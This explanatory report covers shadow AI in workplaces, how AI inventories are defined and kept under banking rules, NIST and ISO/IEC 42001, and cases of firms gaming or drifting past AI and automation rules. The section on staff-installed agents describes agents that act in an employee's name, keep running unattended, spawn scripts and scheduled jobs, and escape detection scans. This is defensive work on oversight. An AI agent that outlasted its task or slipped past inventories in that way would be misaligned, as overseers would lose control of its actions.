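*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of all 70 clinicians who look after general inpatients at one large American hospital. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in clinical work, although the hospital had not endorsed any AI tool. Of those 36, 28 used OpenEvidence, which is made for medical professionals and draws on published research, and only four used ChatGPT. Most used AI for less than a quarter of the relevant work.

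The evidence on public servants is weaker. In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that half of the public servants who use AI at work rely on public tools, while only 22% of public bodies had adopted AI. In a union survey of 900 New Zealand public servants, which the NZ Herald reported, 94% said their use of AI was their own initiative, and 58% said nobody had told them what they must not upload. Using AI on their own initiative doesn't mean they lacked permission, but employees who haven't been told the rules can easily break them.

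### Why people do it

The simplest reason employees use unapproved AI is that their employer offers nothing suitable. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided AI tools, but only 33% said the approved tools fully met their needs. Thomson Reuters notes that approval cycles in government are long, while anyone can open a free tool at once. In BlackFog's survey, 63% of respondents found it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option.

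*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 physicians, collected in the winter of 2023–24. Some asked ChatGPT for a second opinion on rare cases, and others used it for paperwork that hospital systems handled badly. They mostly used personal accounts on their own devices. The survey included only physicians who already used AI, so it can't show how common such use is.

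Some people may need an approved tool to do their job on equal terms. In *["Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?]*, a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, one participant described being unable to go back and read a chat message while colleagues waited in a meeting.

Managers often know that their staff use unapproved AI tools. In the Cybernews survey, 57% of those using such tools said their direct manager knew and supported it, and 93% of executives and senior managers said they used them too. In BlackFog's survey of large companies, 21% of staff expected their employer to "turn a blind eye" if the work was on time. So "without approval" often means that one part of the organisation has approved a tool that another part doesn't know about. An employee whose manager encourages her to use a chatbot could honestly say she has approval in one survey and say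 she doesn't in another.

### How employers look for it

Employers can search several kinds of record, each with a large blind spot.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Connections from the office to known AI services | Personal phones on mobile data |
| Account permissions | Outside apps that staff have allowed to read company email or files | Text that staff paste in by hand |
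| Expense claims and card statements | Paid subscriptions | Free accounts, and subscriptions that staff pay for themselves |
| Lists of software on company computers | Installed AI programs | Websites, and small scripts that need no installation |

These blind spots include some of the most common ways employees use AI. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, which don't appear in spending records. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* reports one interviewee's view that many British civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones, even though the government favours tools such as Copilot. Blocking a website at the office may push people towards their phones, and the block would then appear from the network records to have worked.

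It is even harder to find staff using an approved tool for an unapproved task. A log can show that the recruiter opened the approved assistant, but not that she asked it to rank applicants. To find that out, the chain would have to read what its staff type, which is intrusive and could damage trust.

Software that monitors AI sessions can measure use directly, which is better evidence than employees' memories. BriefGlance's *The Invisible AI Workforce* (2026) reports that Harmonic Security, a firm that sells such software, analysed nearly two million minutes of sessions and found that employees use personal accounts for work "64.5% of the time". This could mean that 64.5% of work with AI happens in personal accounts, or that 64.5% of the activity in personal accounts is work. Either way, the figure would exclude sessions on devices without the monitoring software.

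### Agents that staff install

A chatbot receives what an employee pastes into it, but an agent she connects to her work account can usually open whatever she can. It may also send messages, change files or run programs in her name. If the recruiter connects one to the applications system, she no longer has to paste in CVs, and the agent might keep sorting new applications after she has stopped thinking about it.

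There are few figures on how often employees connect AI tools to other work systems without approval. In BlackFog's survey, 51% of employees had done so without the IT department's approval or oversight. That is slightly more than the 49% who used unapproved tools, so at least some must have connected an approved tool in an unapproved way, which an inventory that lists only products would not reveal.

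Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's data from nearly 10,000 developers' computers. About half the developers had installed at least one connector that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link a model to files and online services. Some connectors were missing from the company's central inventory. Developers aren't typical employees, and an installed connector isn't necessarily unapproved.

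Agents also leave behind programs, such as scripts and scheduled jobs, and some of these call an AI model themselves. Canale and Soulis argue that shadow AI will grow exponentially if such programs create new ones faster than the employer removes old ones. If every 100 of them led to ten more each month and the employer removed five, the total would grow by 5% a month and double in a little over 14 months. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates. The growth model is mainly useful for showing that an annual staff survey could fall far behind.

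Scanning a computer can reveal AI agents running on it, but can miss some. An agent that calls a model and runs commands looks much like an ordinary program that calls another online service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis tested detection on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and matching programs that used no AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour wrongly flagged every matching program. Their own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. But when an agent worked only intermittently, a single scan caught it about a third of the time. If hourly scans were independent, three would catch it about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³), provided it kept working intermittently throughout.

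Account permissions are probably a better place to start. A company can often require an administrator's consent before any outside app connects to its email or files, and that setting applies on any device the employee uses. It would not stop an agent that works through a browser where the employee is already logged in.

### Harm so far

The best-known case is Samsung's. According to Canale and Soulis, the company banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. They don't report that anyone misused the code.

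In IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, one in five of the breached organisations reported a breach involving shadow AI. Because the study covered only organisations that had suffered a breach, this figure does not give an ordinary company's risk. The study is also the source of the most quoted cost of shadow AI, an extra $670,000 per breach, but accounts of that figure differ. Canale and Soulis write that a breach cost that much more on average at organisations where shadow AI was common, whereas Journal of Accountancy describes it as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI instead of approved AI. If Canale and Soulis are right, the figure is only a correlation, and companies that lose track of their AI may have weaker security in general.

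Most other figures describe exposure to risk. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 48% of AI users had uploaded company information to a public tool. Some of those uploads may have broken privacy law or a contract, but the survey did not cover their consequences. In the same study, 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes at work, including mistakes with approved tools.

The more serious predictions have not yet been confirmed. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists operational decision support among the reported uses, and an error there could be dangerous. None of the three studies of doctors measured patient outcomes, but 71% of the British doctors who used generative AI said it reduced their workload.

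### Bans, approved tools and amnesties

In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 67% of AI users whose employer had banned generative AI said they had broken policy, compared with 33% of those whose employer had no policy. The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective, but the figures are easy to misread. Almost any use of generative AI breaks a ban, while employees whose employer has no policy have little to break. The 67% is also a share of AI users only, so it leaves out people who obeyed the ban and used no AI.

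A fair test would compare how many people use AI with and without a ban. The study provides weak evidence that rules deter some people. Among employees who never use AI at work, 14% said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed. This group is about 4% of all employees. Only 6% said their employer had a ban, so the effect might be considerable, although some of the 4% may work where there is no formal ban.

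Blease and colleagues found that doctors who reported a ban on generative AI were more likely to use it than other doctors. Only 35 doctors reported a ban, however, and an employer may issue one because staff are already using the tools. Some of the blind and low-vision professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) admitted to secretly using such tools at companies that prohibited them.

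Approved alternatives seem more promising, because they address the main reason people give for using AI without approval. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which Google sponsored, draws on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. In organisations that scored low on providing tools and support, 64% of enthusiastic AI users had used personal logins and 70% had used AI without their manager knowing. Supporters cite these figures, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The score partly depends on whether staff use workplace tools or personal ones, so some of the link between low scores and unapproved use comes from how the score is calculated.

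Approving a tool does not end unapproved use. In BlackFog's survey, 34% of employees used free versions of tools that their company had approved, which may lack the data protection of the paid versions. The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), based on 31 interviews in eight administrations, reports that civil servants often experiment with commercial tools outside official channels. The Centre's full report shows that several of those administrations already had internal assistants or were testing them.

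An amnesty lets staff admit to using unapproved tools without being punished. Apparently nobody has published a measurement of its effects. The closest evidence that Canale and Soulis cite is a study of 27 unapproved IT systems. After discovering them, organisations phased some out, replaced others and kept the rest under proper management, so staff who declare a tool may be able to keep it. They would still have little reason to come forward if approval took a year. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, argue that hospitals need to review tools faster and govern them openly.

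The best-supported approach for the supermarket chain is probably to provide a good general assistant, forbid a short list of uses such as ranking applicants, and ask recruiters, without threatening them, how they have been using AI. An honest answer could be expensive, because once the recruiter admits that a chatbot has been choosing the ten best applicants, the chain can no longer say that it doesn't use AI in hiring.

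## How do companies and certifiers decide what goes on the list?

If a recruiter at the supermarket chain admits to ranking applicants with a chatbot, someone there has to decide whether to list the chatbot, the model behind it, or the ranking of applicants. Banks have the most experience with this question, because their supervisors asked them to keep lists of models long before AI laws existed.

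### What a bank counts as a model

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, defined a model as a method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into quantitative estimates. Banks were to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, and to review each one at least once a year. Staff with no stake in the result were to check that each model worked, including models bought from vendors.

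The supervisors worried that a bank would lose money or make bad decisions because a number was wrong or misused, so it didn't matter whether the software had learned from data. A model's inputs could even be expert judgment, as long as the output was a quantity. The lender in the earlier example whose credit manager wrote a points table from experience has no AI system under the EU Act, but it arguably had a model under SR 11-7.

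The definition left out software whose output is words. Under a literal reading, a program that scores each customer complaint from 1 to 10 is a model, but one that summarises the complaints is not. The Federal Reserve said in a footnote that more qualitative approaches were outside the guidance, but that banks should still put them through "a rigorous control process".

### The American replacement

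On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same guidance to the national banks it supervises. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced it, says a model must now be a "complex" method. This excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

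The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving generative AI out. Bank validators typically compare a model's forecasts with what later happened, which is hard to do with a letter-writing chatbot that its supplier keeps changing. Rules written too early might also commit banks to poor tests. But people understand new software least, so novelty is a strange reason to keep it off a risk list. The European Commission's guidelines have nearly the opposite problem, because they treat a method's long use as a possible sign that it is not AI.

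Banks should still apply their general risk management to excluded tools, and supervisors can still act against unsafe practices, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). An opinion piece in American Banker complained that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems with agents on their own. Quartz (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan Chase was already planning to deploy agents later in the year that could work for hours without human intervention.

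The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, filled part of the gap with a framework for bank examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the term a recent executive order uses for what the government previously called AI.) The OCC (2026) says the framework applies mostly to generative AI and agents. It suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much the software can do on its own and how closely people oversee it. By these criteria, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

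That approach suits agents better than the April definition, but it has little force. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework says a complete inventory "may" support a bank's governance but sets no expectations for banks. A national bank that keeps no list of its agents therefore doesn't breach the framework, though an examiner might well ask why it has none.

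Other officials want to go further, or at least ask their own questions. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies that left AI agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

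### The British version

The UK's rule is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. It is close to SR 11-7, with the important change that a model's output can be "quantitative or qualitative", so a language model that summarises complaints probably counts. Under SS1/23, banks should also consider applying the relevant parts of the principles to complex rule-based methods that have a material bearing on business decisions.

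The principles have applied since May 2024, but only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A smaller British bank could run the same chatbot without being covered.

| Software in a bank | US, 2011 | US, April 2026 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table set from a manager's experience | Arguably a model | Probably not | Arguably a model |
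| Logistic regression that scores borrowers | Model | Model, if complex enough | Model |
| Language model that summarises complaints | Probably not | Out of scope | Probably a model |
| Language model that scores complaints | Model | Out of scope | Model |
| Simple rules-based agent that makes payments | Probably not | Out of scope | Probably not, though other controls may apply |

An American bank that followed the April guidance closely could therefore have removed its complaint scorer from its model inventory without changing the software. A large bank would more likely keep the entry, because it already has the record and still has to manage the risk.

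The Prudential Regulation Authority is also more specific about what an entry should contain. An entry should cover the model's purpose, assumptions and limitations, the validators' findings, and when they will next review it. It should also compare the model's intended use with its actual use. That comparison would reveal, for example, that a recruiter was ranking applicants with an assistant her employer had approved for drafting emails.

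### One model, five applications

A definition settles what belongs on a list, but not how many lines it takes up. Suppose the supermarket chain licenses one language model from its developer and builds five applications on it:

- a writing assistant for office staff, which recruiters also use to rank job applicants
- a chatbot that answers customers' questions
- a tool that summarises supplier contracts
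- a tool that translates product labels
- a restocking program, in which three agents check the shelves, place orders and pay invoices

There are six use cases because the writing assistant is used for two tasks. The right-hand column shows what the chain could overlook once the EU's high-risk rules apply if it kept only that count.

| Unit | Count | Duties and checks that the list would miss |
|---|---|---|
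| Model | 1 | Everything that depends on use, including the duties for hiring tools and the duty to tell customers they are talking to a machine |
| Supplier | 1 | The same duties, and new tests if the supplier substitutes a different model |
| Application | 5 | The duties for hiring tools, because the assistant is listed as a drafting aid |
| Use case | 6 | New tests of all six uses when the shared model changes, and limits on what each agent may do |
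| Agent | 3 | All duties for the four applications without agents, including hiring |

All of these counts are correct. The chain's lawyers will want to count use cases, because the EU classifies systems by purpose. Its buyers need to count suppliers, because those are the companies they can negotiate with. The security team has to know which agent can pay an invoice and how to stop it.

A count by use case would not show that the six entries share a model. If the developer replaces that model, the new version might summarise contracts better but translate allergen warnings worse. A manager who knows only about the contract tool would see only the improvement. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks for a firm-wide inventory partly because separate departmental lists can hide dependencies between models.

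The chain could solve this by linking its records. One supplier, one model, five applications, six use cases and three agents make 16 short records, and if the model changed, the chain could follow the links to find everything built on it. A small company could manage with a spreadsheet with one row per use case and columns for the supplier, the model and any agents. If it can keep only one count, use cases are probably the best thing to count, because they come closest to describing how the software affects people.

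Companies also have to decide whether to list each kind of agent or each running copy. If the restocking program uses three kinds of agent and each of the chain's 200 shops runs its own copy of the program, 600 agents are running. Listing all 600 would help an engineer find a faulty one, but three entries are enough for deciding which safeguards apply, as long as all copies of the same kind have the same permissions. If a shop manager allows one copy to spend more than the others, that copy needs its own entry.

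### Building the inventory and keeping it current

Most companies start with an intake form, which a department fills in before it buys or builds something. The form works for new projects but misses AI features added later in updates. The company can send questionnaires to find older software, but a question such as "Do you use AI?" makes it easy for departments to say no, much as California's state bodies reported that they had no high-risk systems.

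Asking what the software does works better. The supermarket's personnel director would honestly deny using AI in hiring, but she could probably say whether any screen puts applicants in order. If she says yes, someone with technical knowledge can work out whether the order comes from a model or from the date of application.

Automated discovery, such as searching network traffic or account permissions, can find tools that nobody reported. It has the blind spots described earlier for staff use, and it can't fill in the most important fields. A scan might show that the restocking program calls a language model 4,000 times a day, but not whether the model's answers determine which supplier gets paid.

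The OCC framework suggests a fuller entry for an agent than for a traditional model. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank might document what the agent is and is not designed to do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person should review its work or suspend it. The entry for the agent that pays invoices might say that it can pay approved suppliers up to €5,000 and must stop if the bank details have changed.

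An entry also needs an owner. In British banks, the model's owner is accountable for keeping the record accurate, and its users are accountable for using the model only for its intended purpose. The split makes sense because a developer may not know what a branch manager does with the output. It also means an entry may need to name more than one person.

The record goes out of date unless something prompts its owner to review it. The OCC framework suggests reassessing a use when it changes materially. For privacy, it mentions a new model, provider, data source or purpose. A company could sensibly also reassess a use when its permissions widen, a serious error occurs or its owner leaves. An annual review is useful for catching changes that nobody thought were material, but the new US guidance no longer calls for one.

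Retired systems should stay on the list for a while. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants records of decommissioned models because the reasons for dropping one can help the bank build the next. A rejected job applicant may also complain months after the employer has switched to another program, and someone will have to find out which version scored her.

### What NIST asks for

Outside banking, many American companies take their guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that an organisation have a way to inventory its AI systems and devote resources to this according to its own risk priorities.

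In its companion playbook, NIST advises organisations to decide which systems to list, which details to record and who maintains the inventory. NIST prefers a list of every system, but accepts a minimum that covers those that are high-risk or used in high-stakes settings. The details might include documentation, links to source code, incident response plans and the names of the people responsible.

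Even if the supermarket chain listed only high-risk AI, it would still have to check its payroll software to find the column that ranks applicants. A compromise that takes less work is to list everything in a line or two and write full entries only for the systems that could do serious harm.

NIST's definition of an AI system is also wider than the EU's. It covers machine-based systems that generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations for a given set of objectives, but doesn't require them to infer how to generate those outputs, so a computer that applies a hand-made points table could qualify. A company that works in both the US and the EU can use the wider definition for its inventory and record whether each entry counts as AI under the EU AI Act.

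### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certification body audits the organisation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years with a check each year.

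The organisation decides what the management system covers, which might be the whole company, one office or a single product. The standard requires it to consider its circumstances and the needs of customers, regulators and others when setting this scope, and to document the result. The auditors check that the scope makes sense and that the organisation meets the requirements within it. They have no reason to search for AI elsewhere in the company, and they examine only a sample of what is in scope.

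For example, in November 2024 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced an accredited certificate covering four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several developers; Q Business, an office assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The certificate did not cover Rekognition, AWS's service for analysing images and comparing faces.

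| A buyer's question in November 2024 | What the scope tells the buyer |
|---|---|
| Has an outside auditor examined how AWS manages Bedrock? | Yes |
| Has one examined how AWS manages Rekognition? | Not for this certificate |
| Is a particular model on Bedrock accurate enough for sorting complaints? | Nothing, because the audit concerns management, not the results of one model on one task |
| Does the certificate cover a hiring tool that the buyer builds on Bedrock? | No |
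| Does AWS know about all the AI its own staff use? | Nothing |

Certification costs money, and it is normal for a company to start with a few products that customers ask about, so missing services are not evidence of bad management. Companies also extend the scope of their certification over time, so a buyer should read the current certificate rather than rely on an old announcement or a logo on a website.

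A buyer can also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the organisation lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out any from the standard's annex. If the supermarket's software vendor holds a certificate for "development of payroll software", the first question is whether the audit covered the "best match" column, because a valid certificate may still be irrelevant to the applicants that column ranks.

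The certificate also does not show that a system complies with the EU AI Act, because the Act's high-risk requirements apply to each system, while ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation that runs it. The certificate is some evidence that a supplier has someone responsible for AI and a procedure for assessing its effects, which is more than many vendors in the American city studies could show.

### How many companies have a list

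There is little independent evidence on how many companies keep an AI inventory, and even less on how complete the inventories are. The closest figures come from a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of 118 financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of these firms, 75% already used AI. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partially, largely because other companies had developed the models.

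A firm can list a supplier's fraud detector without understanding how it works. The survey also relied on firms' own answers, so it would not include any AI that a firm had never noticed. But the surveyed firms are among the most closely supervised companies in the country, and an average retailer or manufacturer probably doesn't know its AI any better.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, reviewed selected banks in 2024 and counted AI inventories among the good practices it saw. The review shows that large banks can keep such lists, but not how common they are elsewhere. The authority did not publish a measure of what the lists missed.

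For ordinary companies, the evidence is indirect. Fewer than a quarter of the German companies in Bitkom's survey had rules for using AI. A company without rules is unlikely to have a careful inventory, so most of the surveyed companies probably didn't have one, although the survey didn't ask. The connectors that a security vendor found missing from central inventories are more direct evidence, but the vendor has a commercial interest in finding gaps.

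Audits of US federal agencies are still the best guide to what a thorough check would find in a company. The tax agency was legally required to keep an inventory and had several years of practice, but its list still had gaps. Most private companies have no such requirement and no outside auditor looking for omissions. A bank with a long-established model inventory could have a better list, but there is no good reason to expect one from companies in general.

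## Are the boundaries gamed, or do they drift?

Gaming means changing a system's design, label or paperwork to take it outside a rule while its effect stays the same. An American bank would have been gaming its supervisors' guidance if, in 2025, it had made its complaint scorer print "mild" or "serious" instead of a number so that the guidance no longer covered it, while staff went on using it as before. If the bank had instead dropped the scorer from its model inventory in 2026, it would have been following its supervisors, who deliberately left generative AI out of their new guidance.

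The boundary would drift if nobody changed the scorer but staff gradually stopped using it and relied instead on a program that summarises complaints. The inventory would then cover fewer of the bank's decisions, although nobody had planned that.

Proving drift only requires showing that coverage changed without anyone deciding that it should. Gaming is harder to prove because it requires evidence of intent, and most such evidence also has an innocent explanation.

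| Evidence | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A new label on a product that works as before | The company wanted a different legal class | The old label was misleading |
| A design that changed when a law took effect | The law prompted the change | The change removed the danger the law was aimed at |
| Many systems just below a threshold | Developers are stopping short of it | Budgets or chip supplies run out at about that size |
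| A document or statement that gives the motive | Someone wanted to escape the rule | They had other reasons as well |

For example, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now sells its "Full Self-Driving" software in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". The new name describes the product's legal class better than the old one did. Similarly, if a software firm removes the ranking function from its hiring tool to qualify for the EU's exemption, the change affects how applicants are treated, as the legislators wanted.

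Merely reading a rule in one's own favour is not gaming either. The New York employers who shelved their bias audits may have done this without changing how they hire.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sorts possible ways of avoiding the EU AI Act by whether they target its scope, exemptions or categories, but reports that documented cases were still scarce. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, so companies have had little reason to avoid them yet.

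### Looking for models just below a threshold

The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP gives developers a reason to stop training just short of it. A researcher could test whether they do by counting the models slightly below and slightly above the threshold. If developers ignored it, a model in that narrow range would be about equally likely to fall on either side.

If six of eight such models were below the line, that would prove little, because chance alone would put at least six there about 14% of the time. If 15 of 20 were below it, the figure would be about 2%, and chance would be a poor explanation. The researcher would still have to check that models weren't already clustered there before the EU chose the threshold. Outsiders also often have to estimate training compute, and a modest error could put a model on the wrong side of the line.

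Critics have called compute thresholds easy to game. That is a reasonable prediction from the incentives, but it isn't evidence that any developer has deliberately kept a model below a threshold.

### Police software that tracks clothes instead of faces

The clearest statement of motive concerns Track, a program from the video analytics company Veritone. An officer can use it to search recorded video by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, and to assemble a timeline of one person's movements across several cameras. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025), Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had been using it since August 2024.

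The United States has no federal law on face recognition, but Marketplace (2025) reports that at least a dozen states limit it. Maine and Montana sharply restrict its use by police, and San Francisco and Oakland ban it almost completely. Such laws often refer to biometric data, which generally means lasting features such as a face or a fingerprint. The Marshall Project (2025) says Track escapes most of these laws because it isn't based on biometric data. A system that follows someone by a red scarf escapes the EU's biometrics entry for a similar reason.

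Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that the "whole vision" behind Track was to help identify suspects "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Companies rarely state such a motive so openly. His second reason was that Track works when a face is hidden or out of view, and he hoped it would clear innocent people as well as catch guilty ones. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, called Track a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of a video faster, not a general surveillance tool.

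Whether Track has the same effect as face recognition is less clear. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that someone may wear the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, and considers tracking them across many videos "pretty equivalent to face recognition". But people can change their coats, and searching for a coat doesn't by itself produce a name, whereas matching a face against a database of photographs can. Track does reach further in one respect, because police can use it on footage too poor for face recognition.

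The argument that Track relies only on things people can change is also weaker than it sounds. Body size is hard to change, and a company spokesperson said the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users can't search by it.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether any police force uses Track in a place that bans face recognition, which MIT Technology Review could not establish. A force with no such ban might buy it simply to save time. Comparing purchases before and after bans would help, but police records are poor. Even for face recognition, most departments don't have to report when they use it and few keep records, according to Fortune (2025).

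So Steelberg's statement is good evidence that Veritone designed Track partly around the laws, but it doesn't show that any police force has used Track to get around a ban. The evidence is more direct for ordinary face recognition, where Fortune reports that some officers ask police in other jurisdictions to run searches for them. Whether this is gaming or a plain breach depends on how the local law is worded.

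Fortune also notes that Virginia and New Orleans have reversed their bans. Those reversals reduced coverage too, but lawmakers chose them, so they are neither gaming nor drift.

### Driving software that counts as driver assistance

The case of Tesla's driving software is harder to judge, because the favourable classification may be correct. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed, but a driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, it can drive itself under certain conditions. California treats cars as autonomous from Level 3 upwards. Their makers need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and have to disclose crashes and when the self-driving system disengages.

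Tesla classifies its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) as Level 2. Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current ‘Full Self-Driving Beta’ Will Always Be a Level 2*, a copy of an article from The Drive, quotes a company lawyer telling the DMV that a feature for city streets "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". The lawyer also said the final release would be Level 2.

Meanwhile, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was predicting Level 5 (full automation) by the end of 2021. The California DMV (2021) later released its notes of a March 2021 call in which a Tesla representative said Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality".

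Tesla had technical grounds for telling the DMV that its software was not autonomous, though a sceptic could conclude that it said so to avoid the paperwork while promising customers autonomy. It told the DMV that the software could not move up a level until drivers had to intervene only once in every one or two million miles. Its lawyer listed construction zones, emergency vehicles and bad weather among the situations that the software might not recognise or handle.

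In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021) makes the best case that the state should have applied its testing rules anyway. He distinguishes what a system can safely do now from what its developer wants it to become. FSD was driver assistance by the first measure, but by the second it was an unfinished self-driving system that selected customers were testing on public roads. California's testing rules were written for test drives with a human at the wheel who is ready to take over, so exempting cars because they need a supervisor would exempt those same test drives.

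This argument is difficult to apply because it depends on the developer's goal. Tesla's lawyer and chief executive described different goals, so the car's class would depend on which of them the DMV believed.

The California DMV has kept Tesla's FSD in the driver-assistance class. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it said that cars with these features cannot operate as autonomous vehicles. It was ruling against Tesla over misleading advertising at the time, so it had no obvious reason to favour the company.

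The dispute now concerns the ride service Tesla calls "Robotaxi," which uses FSD with a driver at the wheel. Gizmodo's *California Regulator Says Tesla's 'Robotaxis' Are More Like a Limo* reports that a senior official at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses such services, said Tesla holds the same type of permit as a limousine company. EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) lists what Tesla's competitors Waymo and Zoox have to report and Tesla doesn't, including the location of each trip, the miles driven, and every time a car is stuck for more than two minutes.

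Waymo asked the CPUC to extend its quarterly reporting requirement to Level 2 services. Tesla (2025) replied that this would treat two different technologies as one, give the agency too much data of little value, and discourage companies from using software that saves lives. It said the CPUC could instead request data on particular trips and consult the crash reports that companies already send to the federal government. Tesla (2026) also said it would accept reasonable separate rules for Level 2 services. Its earlier reply had mentioned driver training and notice to passengers.

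Waymo also has a stake in its proposal, because it would benefit if a competitor had more paperwork. But crash reports are a poor substitute for trip data, because they don't show how far the cars drove or how often they got stuck. The CPUC seems in no hurry to settle this. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, covers permits, exemptions and airports but not Level 2 rides.

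Tesla benefits from the Level 2 class and has lobbied openly to keep the duties light, but no document shows that it limited or redesigned the software to stay in that class. The class also has a drawback for Tesla. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* notes that companies must complete extensive testing and reporting before California lets them remove the driver, and Tesla has logged no autonomous test miles there for six years. The charge of gaming is therefore unproven, although Smith may still be right that the DMV drew the line in the wrong place.

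### Claiming AI that isn't there

A company may also want its product to look more automated than it is. The DMV found that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with a claim that the system could make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla took corrective action to avoid having its dealer licence suspended, then sued to overturn the ruling. In a filing quoted by KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), Tesla said that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they do not make the car autonomous. It also objected that the DMV had produced no consumer who had been misled.

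There is still a gap between the advertising and the fine print. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a recent Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old who, according to the fine print, has to watch the road.

Other companies have claimed to use AI when they did not, a practice regulators call AI washing. Fortune (2024) reports that in March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making false and misleading statements about their use of AI. The two firms paid a combined $400,000, including $225,000 from Delphia, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*.

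State of AI, a website that tracks such cases, describes the SEC's January 2025 action against Presto Automation as the first against a publicly traded company. Presto sold restaurants an AI product that took customers' orders, and the SEC objected to what Presto had failed to disclose about it. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, acted against Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for a product that achieved 53%. Workado exaggerated how well its AI worked, whereas Delphia had not used AI in the way it claimed.

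*AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) counts at least 12 FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing since 2024. The count is weak evidence of how common false claims are, since it depends on which cases the FTC chose to pursue.

Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, blames competitive pressure to look technologically advanced. A company's sales staff may therefore want to call a product AI because customers will pay more for it, while its lawyers would prefer to call it ordinary software on a compliance form. An inspector who searched advertisements for the word "AI" would find firms like Delphia but miss a payroll supplier that never mentions its ranking column.

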